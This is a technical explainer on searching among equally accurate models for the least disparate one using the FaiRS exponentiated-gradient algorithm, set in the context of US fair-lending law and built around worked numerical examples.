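# Finding the least disparate model among equally accurate ones with exponentiated gradient methods

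## What does it mean to search for the least disparate model among equally good ones?

Banks, courts and employers use statistical models to score people on how likely they are to default on a loan, reoffend or do well in a job. A developer usually trains such a model by choosing, from a family of candidates, the one with the lowest average error on past cases. For many of these problems, the family contains many other models with nearly the same error, and these can differ considerably in the average scores they give to men and women, or to Black and white applicants. Searching for the least disparate model means setting a limit on error and then finding, among all the models within that limit, the one with the smallest gap between groups. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) formulates the problem this way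 and gives an algorithm for it called Fairness in the Rashomon Set (FaiRS).

Much of the demand for this search comes from American lending. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a lender whose scoring model hurts a protected group can defend it as a business necessity, but may still lose if someone produces a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that serves the same business need with less adverse effect. (The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed this form of liability from its main lending regulation.) Lenders therefore search to show examiners that they looked, plaintiffs and outside auditors search to show that a better model existed, and regulators want to know whether a disparity was necessary for accuracy or arose only because of which model the lender happened to train. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed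 35 people in and around the industry and found that fear of examinations drove the work much more than fear of lawsuits. Most of those who described a search used a crude method, removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those within 1 to 2 per cent of the best performance.

### Why equally accurate models differ

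The statistician Leo Breiman named the phenomenon after *Rashomon*, the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same crime. Breiman (2001) gave the example of finding the best linear regression on five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have a squared error within 1 per cent of the lowest, each with a different set of variables that seem to matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data.

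Breiman worried about explanation, but the important fact for fairness is that models with the same error rate can be wrong about different people, as *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains. Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three people in each group are good risks. One model approves all six good risks and wrongly approves the other two men. Another approves the six good risks and wrongly approves one man and one woman. Both models are right about eight of the ten applicants. The first approves all five men but only three of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points, while the second approves four of the five in each group.

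This kind of freedom depends on having errors to redistribute. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces the effect to noise in the outcome. Two applicants with identical files may have different outcomes, so no model of the file can be nearly perfect. Noise also makes models generalise worse, which pushes the analyst towards simpler families, where a larger fraction of the members perform about equally well. Rudin expects less of the effect in tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the chair is either there or it isn't. Default and reoffending are clearly noisy outcomes. By the same reasoning, as Black and colleagues note, this approach can do little to improve a model that already has a low error rate and a large disparity.

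### The benchmark, the tolerance and the set of good models

Write $X$ for a person's features, $A$ for membership of the protected group (1 for members, 0 for others), $Y$ for the outcome, and $f(X)$ for the model's score, a number between 0 and 1. A loss function $l$ puts a price on each miss, for instance the squared difference between score and outcome, and $\text{loss}(f)$ is its average over the population. Given a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models and a loss tolerance $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set, or set of good models, is

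$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{loss}(f) \le \epsilon\}.$$

Coston and colleagues usually take the tolerance from a benchmark model $\tilde f$, such as the credit score a bank already uses:

$$\epsilon = (1+\delta)\,\text{loss}(\tilde f).$$

With a benchmark loss of 0.200 and $\delta = 0.05$, every model in the class with a loss of 0.210 or less counts as good. An auditor needs only the benchmark's average loss, not its formula or individual predictions, so the benchmark can be proprietary. The benchmark also need not belong to the auditor's class $\mathcal{F}$, but if no model in $\mathcal{F}$ has a low enough loss, the set of good models is empty.

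Current definitions differ on which model's loss the tolerance $\delta$ is measured from. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses any reference model with satisfactory performance, while *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses the model with the lowest loss. This choice can matter more than the value of $\delta$. If the incumbent has a loss of 0.200 and the best model in the class has a loss of 0.180, a 5 per cent tolerance allows losses up to 0.210 when measured from the incumbent, but only up to 0.189 when measured from the best model, which excludes the incumbent itself. Lenders tend to talk in percentage points, but $\delta$ is a fraction of the reference loss, so a one-point increase is $\delta = 0.05$ at a 20 per cent error rate and $\delta = 0.5$ at a 2 per cent error rate.

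A looser accuracy tolerance admits many more models. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) derived how fast this set grows and showed that, in large datasets, its average member loses all the accuracy the tolerance allows. A firm that permits a loss of two points should therefore expect to lose two points. They also found that a model drawn at random from the set is much less fair than the fairest one in it, so training for accuracy alone is a poor substitute for searching for a fair model. Their set is the largest possible because it draws on every way of assigning yes or no to the records in the data, including many that ordinary training would never produce. The fairness gain in their theory is therefore an upper limit on what a lender with one model class could get.

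### Measuring disparity

FaiRS covers every measure of the form

$$\text{disparity}(f) = \beta_0\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid \mathcal{E}_0] + \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid \mathcal{E}_1],$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0$ and $\mathcal{E}_1$ are events that pick out people by group and possibly by true outcome, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are weights that the user chooses. In words, it is a weighted sum of two average scores. Different settings give the familiar fairness measures:

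| Measure | $\mathcal{E}_0$ | $\mathcal{E}_1$ | $\beta_0, \beta_1$ | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | $A=0$ | $A=1$ | −1, 1 | Gap in average score between the groups |
| Balance for the positive class | $Y=1, A=0$ | $Y=1, A=1$ | −1, 1 | The same gap among people whose outcome was 1 |
| Balance for the negative class | $Y=0, A=0$ | $Y=0, A=1$ | −1, 1 | The same gap among people whose outcome was 0 |
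| Average score of one group | not used | $A=1$ | 0, 1 | Mean score of the disadvantaged group |

If the protected group's average predicted default risk is 0.30 and everyone else's is 0.18, the statistical parity disparity is +0.12. Zero means no gap for the first three measures. The last has no target value, and a decision maker who uses it wants the disadvantaged group's average risk score to be as low as accuracy permits. Adding the condition $Y=1$ restricts that average to group members with that outcome.

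"Positive" here means only that the analyst coded the outcome as 1. If 1 stands for default, balance for the positive class compares defaulters with one another, and the people a fair-lending advocate probably has in mind, those who would have repaid, are in the negative class. If 1 stands for repayment, the classes are reversed. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that, for yes-or-no classifiers, balance for the positive class is also commonly called equality of opportunity.

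These disparities are differences between group averages, so they can miss differences in how scores are spread within each group. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.1 and half 0.9, the statistical parity disparity is zero, but half of the second group and nobody from the first would score above a cut-off of 0.6. Some fairness criteria don't fit the formula. Calibration requires that a score of 0.3, for example, mean a 30 per cent risk in every group. It doesn't fit because it conditions on the score, which depends on the model, and the events $\mathcal{E}_0$ and $\mathcal{E}_1$ must not. The ratio of approval rates, which many lenders use, doesn't fit either, because it is not a weighted sum of averages.

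### The smallest signed gap and the smallest absolute gap

There are two things one might minimise over the set of good models:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \text{disparity}(f)\ \text{ s.t. }\ \text{loss}(f)\le\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} |\text{disparity}(f)|\ \text{ s.t. }\ \text{loss}(f)\le\epsilon.$$

They can give different answers. Let the benchmark have a loss of 0.200 and a disparity of +0.12, let the tolerance be 0.210, and let the class hold two other good models:

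- Model B: loss 0.206, disparity +0.01
- Model C: loss 0.209, disparity −0.05

The signed problem returns C, because −0.05 is the smaller number. C reverses the gap, giving the higher average score to the group that had the lower one. The absolute problem returns B, which most people would call the least disparate model.

The signed version is still useful, mainly to auditors. Solving it once as a minimum and once as a maximum gives the range of disparities that good models in the class can produce, here −0.05 to +0.12, and shows where the benchmark falls in it. Coston and colleagues found a reversal in real data when they audited COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. If the whole range lies above zero, no good model in the class closes the gap, and the signed and absolute problems have the same solution. They also have the same solution when the quantity being minimized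 is the average score of a single group, which cannot be negative.

Researchers can list the whole set of good models for some simple classes, such as small decision trees, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes enumeration as generally intractable. Otherwise, they have to sample from the set or optimise over it directly, as FaiRS does.

### A limit on loss or a limit on disparity

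Most work on fair machine learning poses the problem the other way round. Agarwal and colleagues, whose algorithm FaiRS adapts, fix the disparity they will allow and then minimise error:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \text{loss}(f)\ \text{ s.t. }\ |\text{disparity}(f)|\le d.$$

Zafar and colleagues (2015) had already proposed this reversal in *Fairness Constraints*, minimising unfairness under a limit on loss, with the business necessity defence explicitly in mind. They used a narrower measure of unfairness, the covariance between group membership and distance from the classifier's decision boundary.

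The two formulations trace out the same curve. Let $T(d)$ be the lowest loss attainable with a disparity of at most $d$. Loosening the disparity limit can never raise $T$. Suppose that $T$ is strictly falling up to $d$, and use $T(d)$ as the loss tolerance in the other problem. No model with a disparity $d'$ below $d$ can meet that tolerance, because its loss is at least $T(d')$, which is more than $T(d)$. The smallest attainable disparity is therefore $d$, so both problems give the same point. With the models above, a disparity limit of 0.01 leads to B, at a loss of 0.206, and a loss limit of 0.206 also leads to B. The match fails only where a limit no longer binds, for instance when the loss tolerance is higher than the lowest loss attainable at zero disparity. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) adds that, over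 all possible classifiers and for disparities that are linear in the predictions, the curve is convex, so each further equal cut in disparity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the last one.

The two approaches differ in which limit someone has to justify in advance. Sometimes an outside rule sets a disparity limit, and it is then natural to minimise error subject to that limit. Under US employment guidelines, for example, each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Coston and colleagues argue that without such a rule, a bank would struggle to say what difference in average credit scores between groups is acceptable, but could easily name an acceptable default rate among approved loans.

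"Easily" looks too strong, because Black and colleagues heard in the 2026 interviews that firms nearly always set the performance threshold ad hoc, after arguments between the modelling and fair-lending teams. Some modellers would reject an alternative at 0.49 when the baseline is 0.50 on a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers. Two interviewees complained that firms let an ageing model decline by more than this before retraining it, and one cited 2.5 or even 5 per cent. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports several rules of thumb: staying within one or two percentage points of the baseline, staying within its confidence interval, or at least beating an earlier version of the lender's own model. These are all limits on performance, so practice leans towards the FaiRS formulation, but nobody seems to have a principled way of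 choosing the limit.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, argue that average loss is too weak a proxy for business need, because a lender's two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose a default loses the lender $10,000 and a good loan earns $2,000 in interest, and two equally accurate models each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 applicants. If one approves 50 defaulters and refuses 50 good borrowers, its mistakes cost $600,000. If the other approves 70 defaulters and refuses 30 good borrowers, its mistakes cost $760,000. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun therefore require an alternative to do no worse than the baseline on each error rate separately. A user of FaiRS could partly address the problem with a loss function that gives more weight to the more expensive mistake, but a limit on the average would still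 allow one kind of error to rise if the other fell enough to offset it.

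## How does the exponentiated gradient method turn the search into a game?

An ordinary training routine takes weighted examples and returns one model with low error, but it cannot limit loss while minimising a gap between groups. To do both, Coston and colleagues set a penalty for excess loss, train a model under that penalty, adjust the penalty according to the model's loss, and repeat. This amounts to a game between two players, one choosing models and the other choosing the penalty. The result is the average of all the models trained.

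### Searching over mixtures of models

Instead of a single model $f$, let the answer be a probability distribution $Q$ over the models in $\mathcal{F}$. Anyone using it draws a model from $Q$ afresh for each prediction. The loss and disparity of $Q$ are then weighted averages:

$$\text{loss}(Q)=\sum_{f} Q(f)\,\text{loss}(f), \qquad \text{disparity}(Q)=\sum_{f} Q(f)\,\text{disparity}(f).$$

The second equation holds because the events $\mathcal{E}_0$ and $\mathcal{E}_1$ pick out the same people whichever model comes up in the draw. The signed problem becomes

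$$\min_{Q\in\Delta(\mathcal{F})} \text{disparity}(Q)\ \text{ s.t. }\ \text{loss}(Q)\le\epsilon,$$

where $\Delta(\mathcal{F})$ is the set of all distributions over $\mathcal{F}$. Both expressions are linear in the probabilities $Q(f)$, however complicated the models themselves are. The set of distributions is also convex, meaning that a blend of two distributions is another distribution, whereas there is generally no decision tree halfway between two decision trees. The result is a linear programme with one variable for every model in the class. That is usually far too many to write down, so the algorithm has to bring in models one at a time.

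Mixing can also give a better answer than any single model, which is the reason Agarwal and colleagues give for allowing it. In the earlier example, the three models were the benchmark (loss 0.200, disparity +0.12), Model B (0.206, +0.01) and Model C (0.209, −0.05). Tightening the loss tolerance from 0.210 to 0.206 rules out Model C on its own and leaves Model B as the best single model. But a mixture that uses the benchmark a third of the time and Model C two thirds of the time also has a loss of 0.206, and its disparity is only 0.0067.

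### The Lagrangian and its saddle point

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint in one expression:

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\text{disparity}(Q)+\lambda\,\bigl(\text{loss}(Q)-\epsilon\bigr),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le B.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much disparity each unit of excess loss counts for. At $\lambda=20$, a mixture whose loss is 0.001 over the tolerance has 0.02 added to its disparity, and one whose loss is 0.001 under it has 0.02 subtracted. The bound $B$ (unrelated to Model B) is the largest value $\lambda$ can take.

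In this game, a model player chooses $Q$ to make $L$ small and a multiplier player chooses $\lambda$ to make it large, so $L$ is the first player's loss and the second player's gain. If $Q$ is within the tolerance, the multiplier player can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, and $L$ equals $\text{disparity}(Q)$. If $Q$ exceeds the tolerance, the multiplier player's best choice is $\lambda = B$. A model player who minimises the worst-case value of $L$ therefore solves the original problem, as long as $B$ is large enough that exceeding the tolerance never benefits that player.

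A saddle point is a pair $(Q^*,\lambda^*)$ from which neither player can gain by moving alone. Agarwal and colleagues point out that one must exist, because $L$ is linear in each player's choice and both sets of choices are convex, closed and bounded. It then makes no difference who moves first:

$$\min_{Q}\max_{\lambda} L(Q,\lambda)=\max_{\lambda}\min_{Q} L(Q,\lambda)=L(Q^*,\lambda^*).$$

This fails if the model player has to choose a single model. In the example with $B=50$, a model player who moves first picks Model B, which gives an objective value of 0.01. If the multiplier player moves first, its best multiplier is about 18.9, and the model player can then lower the objective value to 0.0067 with either the benchmark or Model C. The mixture removes this difference. Its loss is exactly at the tolerance, so its objective value is 0.0067 for every multiplier.

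Model C has 0.17 less disparity than the benchmark and 0.009 more loss, and dividing the first difference by the second gives the multiplier of 18.9. In this example, the multiplier is also the rate at which the smallest attainable disparity falls as the loss limit rises, so raising the limit by 0.001 would reduce that disparity by about 0.019.

### One round of play

The algorithm looks for the saddle point by playing the game repeatedly. It keeps a running score $\theta$ for the loss constraint, starting from $\theta_1=0$, and uses a learning rate $\eta$ to control how fast the price moves. Round $t$ goes as follows:

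1. Set the price: $\lambda_t = B\,\dfrac{\exp(\theta_t)}{1+\exp(\theta_t)}$.
2. Train the best response $h_t$, the model that minimises $\text{disparity}(h)+\lambda_t\,\text{loss}(h)$.
3. Average the play so far. $\hat Q_t$ gives probability $1/t$ to each of $h_1,\dots,h_t$, and $\hat\lambda_t$ is the mean of $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_t$.
4. Stop if neither player could gain more than a chosen accuracy $\nu$ by deviating from these averages.
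5. Otherwise update the score, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\bigl(\text{loss}(h_t)-\epsilon\bigr)$, and start the next round.

Because $L$ is linear in $Q$, no mixture can beat the best single model in it, so the model player needs only a single model in step 2. One call to a training routine on suitably reweighted data finds it. In practice all averages are computed from the training sample, so Coston and colleagues adjust the tolerance slightly to allow for sampling error.

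The score $\theta$ is $\eta$ times the total excess loss of all the models trained so far. The multiplier on excess loss starts at $B/2$, and the formula in step 1 keeps every later value between 0 and $B$. If the models so far have, on balance, exceeded the tolerance, the score is positive and the multiplier is above $B/2$, so training the next model puts more weight on accuracy. If they have been under the tolerance on balance, the multiplier falls below $B/2$ and the next model can give up some accuracy for a smaller gap.

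The name "exponentiated gradient" comes from the form of the update. The excess loss, $\text{loss}(h_t)-\epsilon$, is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$. Ordinary gradient ascent would add a multiple of it to the price and cut the result off at 0 or $B$. Here the gradient goes into an exponent and multiplies the ratio of the price to the unused part of its range:

$$\frac{\lambda_{t+1}}{B-\lambda_{t+1}}=\frac{\lambda_t}{B-\lambda_t}\,\exp\!\bigl(\eta\,(\text{loss}(h_t)-\epsilon)\bigr).$$

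With $B=50$, $\eta=10$ and a price of 25, a model that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01 raises the price to about 26.2.

Agarwal and colleagues took this rule from Kivinen and Warmuth (1997) and note that in their setting it is equivalent to Hedge, an algorithm by Freund and Schapire. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace the same idea through machine learning, optimisation and game theory. The method gives each option a weight and multiplies it every round by a factor that depends on how well the option did. In constrained problems the options are the constraints, and weight builds up on those that earlier solutions satisfied poorly. The signed version of FaiRS has two options, the loss constraint and a dummy option that holds the unused weight $B-\lambda$ and whose reward is always zero.

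### When to stop, and what a null result means

The stopping test compares the current averages with the best that each player could do against them. Write

$$\underline{L}_t=\min_h L(h,\hat\lambda_t),\qquad \overline{L}_t=\max_{0\le\lambda\le B}L(\hat Q_t,\lambda),$$

$$\nu_t=\max\bigl\{L(\hat Q_t,\hat\lambda_t)-\underline{L}_t,\ \ \overline{L}_t-L(\hat Q_t,\hat\lambda_t)\bigr\}.$$

The first difference is how much the model player would gain by switching to the best response against the average multiplier, and computing it takes a second training run in each round. The second is how much the multiplier player would gain by switching, and computing it needs no training, because the best multiplier is 0 if $\hat Q_t$ is within the tolerance and $B$ otherwise. The larger of the two, $\nu_t$, is the duality gap, and the algorithm stops once $\nu_t$ is at most $\nu$.

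A small gap is useful because it limits how far the answer can be from the best one. Let $Q$ be any mixture within the tolerance. When the algorithm stops with averages $\hat Q$ and $\hat\lambda$,

$$\text{disparity}(\hat Q)-\nu\ \le\ L(\hat Q,\hat\lambda)\ \le\ L(Q,\hat\lambda)+\nu\ \le\ \text{disparity}(Q)+\nu.$$

The first inequality holds because the multiplier player could not gain more than $\nu$ by setting the multiplier to zero, and the second because the model player could not gain more than $\nu$ by switching to $Q$. The third holds because $Q$ incurs no penalty. So the disparity of $\hat Q$ is at most $2\nu$ above that of any mixture within the tolerance. This bound relies on the training routine finding the true best response. If it doesn't, the computed $\underline{L}_t$ is too high and the gap looks smaller than it is.

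A small gap doesn't show that $\hat Q$ meets the loss tolerance, or even that any model does. If every model in the class has too high a loss, the game still has a saddle point, with the price at $B$ and the model player paying the penalty. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, extended the 2018 method from yes-or-no decisions to scores and added a check for constraints that might be impossible to satisfy. FaiRS, which builds on that work, needs the same check. Once the gap is small enough, the algorithm should return "null" in place of a model if

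$$\text{loss}(\hat Q)-\epsilon\ >\ \frac{|\beta_0|+|\beta_1|+2\nu}{B}.$$

If some mixture met the tolerance, the model player would accept excess loss only as far as the drop in disparity outweighed the penalty. Disparity can vary by at most $|\beta_0|+|\beta_1|$, which limits the excess the player would accept when the penalty weight is at its maximum, $B$. A larger excess therefore means that no mixture meets the tolerance on the training data, and the algorithm returns Null. If the algorithm has not converged because the gap is still too large, it runs another round instead.

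The reverse inference isn't safe. Suppose that $B$, the cap on the multiplier, is 10 in the example, where the multiplier needs to reach 18.9. Every round then trains Model C, and the gap goes to zero. The algorithm returns Model C, whose loss of 0.209 exceeds the tolerance of 0.206. The threshold for returning null is about 0.2 here, so that check does not catch the violation. Comparing the returned loss with $\epsilon$ directly would reveal the problem, and a larger $B$ may fix it.

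### Why the averages converge when the latest models don't

The same example, with $B$ back at 50, shows why the algorithm returns an average. The best response is the benchmark when the multiplier on the loss constraint is above 18.9, and Model C when it is below. The multiplier starts at 25, so the algorithm first trains the benchmark repeatedly. The benchmark's loss is 0.006 under the tolerance, so the multiplier falls until it drops below 18.9. The algorithm then switches to Model C, whose loss is 0.003 over the tolerance, and the multiplier starts to rise.

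From then on the two models keep alternating. Each benchmark round lowers the score by twice as much as a Model C round raises it, so in the long run there are two Model C rounds for every benchmark round, the same proportions as in the best mixture. The latest model is never the answer itself, since the benchmark has a disparity of 0.12 and Model C violates the tolerance, but the average over all rounds approaches it. That average includes the opening run of benchmark rounds, whose effect shrinks as later rounds accumulate.

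The general proof goes back to Freund and Schapire (1996) and uses the idea of regret. The multiplier player's regret after $T$ rounds, $r_T$, is how much higher its average payoff would have been, against the models actually trained, if it had used the best fixed multiplier in every round. With a suitable learning rate, exponentiated gradient drives $r_T$ towards zero as $T$ grows. This guarantee assumes only that the payoffs are bounded, so it holds even against an opponent who sees the multiplier and chooses the most damaging reply, as the model player does in this game.

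For any fixed price $\lambda$,

$$L(\hat Q_T,\lambda)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(h_t,\lambda)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(h_t,\lambda_t)+r_T\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\hat Q_T,\lambda_t)+r_T=L(\hat Q_T,\hat\lambda_T)+r_T.$$

The two equalities use linearity. The first inequality is the definition of regret, and the second holds because $h_t$ was the best response to $\lambda_t$, so $\hat Q_T$ cannot do better against that price. The multiplier player therefore gains at most $r_T$ by leaving the average. For the model player and any alternative $Q$,

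$$L(Q,\hat\lambda_T)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(Q,\lambda_t)\ \ge\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(h_t,\lambda_t)\ \ge\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(h_t,\hat\lambda_T)-r_T = L(\hat Q_T,\hat\lambda_T)-r_T,$$

so the model player gains at most $r_T$ as well. The duality gap is no larger than the regret, and it shrinks as the regret does. Nothing in the argument requires the final model $h_T$ to be any good.

In their general treatment of zero-sum games, Arora and colleagues show that the player using multiplicative weights can take its choice from one well-chosen round instead of the average. In FaiRS, this means that at least one of the multipliers $\lambda_t$ is nearly optimal by itself. This result doesn't apply to the model player. In the example, even a multiplier of exactly 18.9 only produces a tie between the benchmark and Model C, and doesn't determine how to mix them.

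Such cycling is common in zero-sum games. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) reports that Bailey and Piliouras (2018) found that when both players use multiplicative weights, their strategies drift away from any equilibrium that mixes all the options. In the continuous-time version, play circles such an equilibrium at a constant Kullback-Leibler divergence from it, according to *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023). These results are about games in which both players adjust gradually, but the model player in FaiRS jumps straight to its best response. They therefore support the general point about averages but are not theorems about this algorithm.

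The averages may also fail to converge if the game changes from round to round. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* for payoffs that vary periodically, even when the equilibrium stays the same. This is a good reason to keep the training data and the tolerance fixed throughout a run.

### What FaiRS changed in the 2018 algorithm

Because Agarwal and colleagues minimise error under limits on unfairness, their Lagrangian has a separate multiplier for each fairness constraint:

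$$L(Q,\lambda)=\text{err}(Q)+\sum_{k}\lambda_k\bigl(\gamma_k(Q)-c_k\bigr),$$

where $\text{err}(Q)$ is the error rate, $\gamma_k(Q)$ measures the $k$-th kind of unfairness and $c_k$ is the amount allowed. For statistical parity, each group's average prediction must be close to the overall average. Each group needs one constraint against being too high and another against being too low, which makes four constraints for two groups. Equalized odds, which imposes the same requirement separately on people with each true outcome, needs eight.

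The prices share a single budget:

$$\lambda_{t,k}=B\,\frac{\exp(\theta_{t,k})}{1+\sum_{k'}\exp(\theta_{t,k'})}.$$

The multipliers always add up to less than $B$, and a constraint that the models keep violating gets a growing share. In the stopping test, the multiplier player's best response is to put all of $B$ on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if $\hat Q$ satisfies every constraint.

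FaiRS keeps this machinery but swaps the objective and the constraint. (The absolute version in the last column has its own section below.)

| | Agarwal and colleagues | FaiRS, signed disparity | FaiRS, absolute disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity minimised | Classification error | Disparity | An upper limit $\xi$ on absolute disparity |
| Constraints | Each group's average close to the overall average | Loss at most $\epsilon$ | Disparity between $-\xi$ and $\xi$; loss at most $\epsilon$ |
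| Multipliers for two groups | 4 for statistical parity | 1 | 3 |
| What raises a price | Too much unfairness | Too much loss | Disparity outside $\pm\xi$, or too much loss |

The swap changes the models the algorithm trains less than one might expect. Suppose the 2018 method had a single constraint on the same signed disparity, with multiplier $\mu$, and used the same loss. Its best response would minimise $\text{loss}(h)+\mu\,\text{disparity}(h)$. Dividing by $\mu$ gives the FaiRS expression with $\lambda=1/\mu$, so the same model is the best response in both games. A FaiRS multiplier of 18.9 units of disparity per unit of loss is equivalent to a multiplier of 0.053 units of loss per unit of disparity in the 2018 method. The two methods differ in what changes the multiplier, and therefore in which limit the final mixture must meet.

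The simplification comes partly from a weaker notion of fairness. *Fair Regression* requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups, which means one constraint for each combination of group, direction and cut-off. With two groups and the 40 cut-offs used in its experiments, that makes 160 multipliers. FaiRS compares only average scores, so the signed problem has a single multiplier.

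With so few constraints, one could skip the game and try a grid of penalty weights, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest. But some good models are not the best response at any weight. In the example, every weight gives the benchmark or Model C, so the grid would miss Model B, the best single model at a tolerance of 0.206.

### The version for absolute disparity

Finding the least disparate model means minimising $|\text{disparity}(Q)|$, but an absolute value is not linear, and the argument for a saddle point needs linearity. Coston and colleagues restore it with a standard device, an extra variable $\xi$ that acts as a ceiling on the gap in both directions:

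$$\min_{Q,\ \xi}\ \xi\quad\text{s.t.}\quad \text{disparity}(Q)\le\xi,\quad -\text{disparity}(Q)\le\xi,\quad \text{loss}(Q)\le\epsilon.$$

The lowest possible ceiling for a given mixture is its absolute disparity, so this is the same problem in linear form. It has three constraints and therefore three multipliers, $\lambda_+$, $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_{\text{cost}}$. After collecting terms, the Lagrangian is

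$$L(\xi,Q,\lambda)=(1-\lambda_+-\lambda_-)\,\xi+(\lambda_+-\lambda_-)\,\text{disparity}(Q)+\lambda_{\text{cost}}\bigl(\text{loss}(Q)-\epsilon\bigr).$$

The model player now chooses both $\xi$ and $Q$. They appear in separate terms, so the algorithm can find the two best responses separately. For $\xi$ only the sign of its coefficient matters:

$$\xi_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \lambda_+ + \lambda_- > 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

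The upper value is 1 because scores lie between 0 and 1, so two group averages cannot differ by more than 1. The model's best response minimises $(\lambda_+-\lambda_-)\,\text{disparity}(h)+\lambda_{\text{cost}}\,\text{loss}(h)$. Training pushes the disparity down when $\lambda_+$ is larger than $\lambda_-$ and up when $\lambda_-$ is larger, which lets the method correct a reversed gap.

The prices follow the shared-budget formula of the 2018 algorithm, and each score adds up the violations of its own constraint:

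$$\begin{aligned}\theta_{+}&\leftarrow\theta_{+}+\eta\,\bigl(\text{disparity}(h_t)-\xi_t\bigr),\\ \theta_{-}&\leftarrow\theta_{-}+\eta\,\bigl(-\text{disparity}(h_t)-\xi_t\bigr),\\ \theta_{\text{cost}}&\leftarrow\theta_{\text{cost}}+\eta\,\bigl(\text{loss}(h_t)-\epsilon\bigr).\end{aligned}$$

In the first round, all three multipliers are $B/4$. The two disparity multipliers cancel, so the first model is the most accurate one in the class. Suppose its disparity is +0.12 and $B>2$, which makes $\xi_1=1$. Then $\theta_+$ falls by $0.88\eta$ and $\theta_-$ by $1.12\eta$. $\lambda_+$ is then larger than $\lambda_-$, so the second round starts to penalise the disparity.

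The ceiling $\xi_t$ is either 0 or 1 in each round, so it too is meaningful only as an average. If the smallest attainable absolute disparity is 0.04, then $\xi_t$ equals 1 in roughly one round out of 25 over a long run. The averaging and the stopping test are the same as before, except that the model player's side now includes $\hat\xi_t$. The threshold for returning null becomes $(1+2\nu)/B$.

This version minimises the absolute value of the mixture's average disparity, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel. With the original tolerance of 0.210, a mixture that uses the benchmark 5 times in 17 and Model C the other 12 has a loss of about 0.206 and a disparity of exactly zero. Yet every prediction comes from either the benchmark, which has a gap of 0.12 in one direction, or Model C, which has a gap of 0.05 in the other.

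## How does each step become an ordinary training problem?

In every round, the algorithm has to find the model that minimises $\text{disparity}(h)+\lambda\,\text{loss}(h)$ for a fixed multiplier $\lambda$. Disparity and loss are both averages over people, so the expression is a sum with one term per person. The algorithm can pass those terms to an ordinary learner as labels and weights.

### From a group gap to a cost per person

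Take yes-or-no predictions first, so that $h(X)$ is 0 or 1 and the loss is the error rate. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of the $n$ people who fall in the events $\mathcal{E}_0$ and $\mathcal{E}_1$. The average prediction in $\mathcal{E}_1$ is a sum over its members divided by $np_1$, and likewise for $\mathcal{E}_0$, so

$$\text{disparity}(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,h(X_i),\qquad s_i=\frac{\beta_0}{p_0}\mathbf{1}\{i\in\mathcal{E}_0\}+\frac{\beta_1}{p_1}\mathbf{1}\{i\in\mathcal{E}_1\}.$$

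Each person's error is $Y_i+(1-2Y_i)\,h(X_i)$. Predicting 1 adds an error if the outcome was 0 and removes one if it was 1. Adding $\lambda$ times the error rate gives

$$L(h,\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,h(X_i)+\text{constant},\qquad C_i=s_i+\lambda(1-2Y_i).$$

The constant contains the tolerance and the average outcome, neither of which depends on $h$. $C_i$ is the extra cost of predicting 1 instead of 0 for person $i$. If $C_i$ is negative, predicting 1 lowers the Lagrangian.

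For statistical parity, the fairness term $s_i$ in the cost of predicting 1 is $1/p_1$ for a member of the protected group and $-1/p_0$ for anyone else. If the protected group makes up a fifth of the data, these values are 5 and $-1.25$. The value is larger in magnitude for the smaller group because one prediction changes a small group's average more. The values sum to zero over the data set, so a rule gains no advantage on this term by predicting 1 for everyone. For balance for the positive class, $s_i$ is zero for anyone whose outcome was not 1, so their cost depends only on accuracy. To find the smallest absolute disparity, the method multiplies $s_i$ by $\lambda_+-\lambda_-$ and replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda_{\text{cost}}$.

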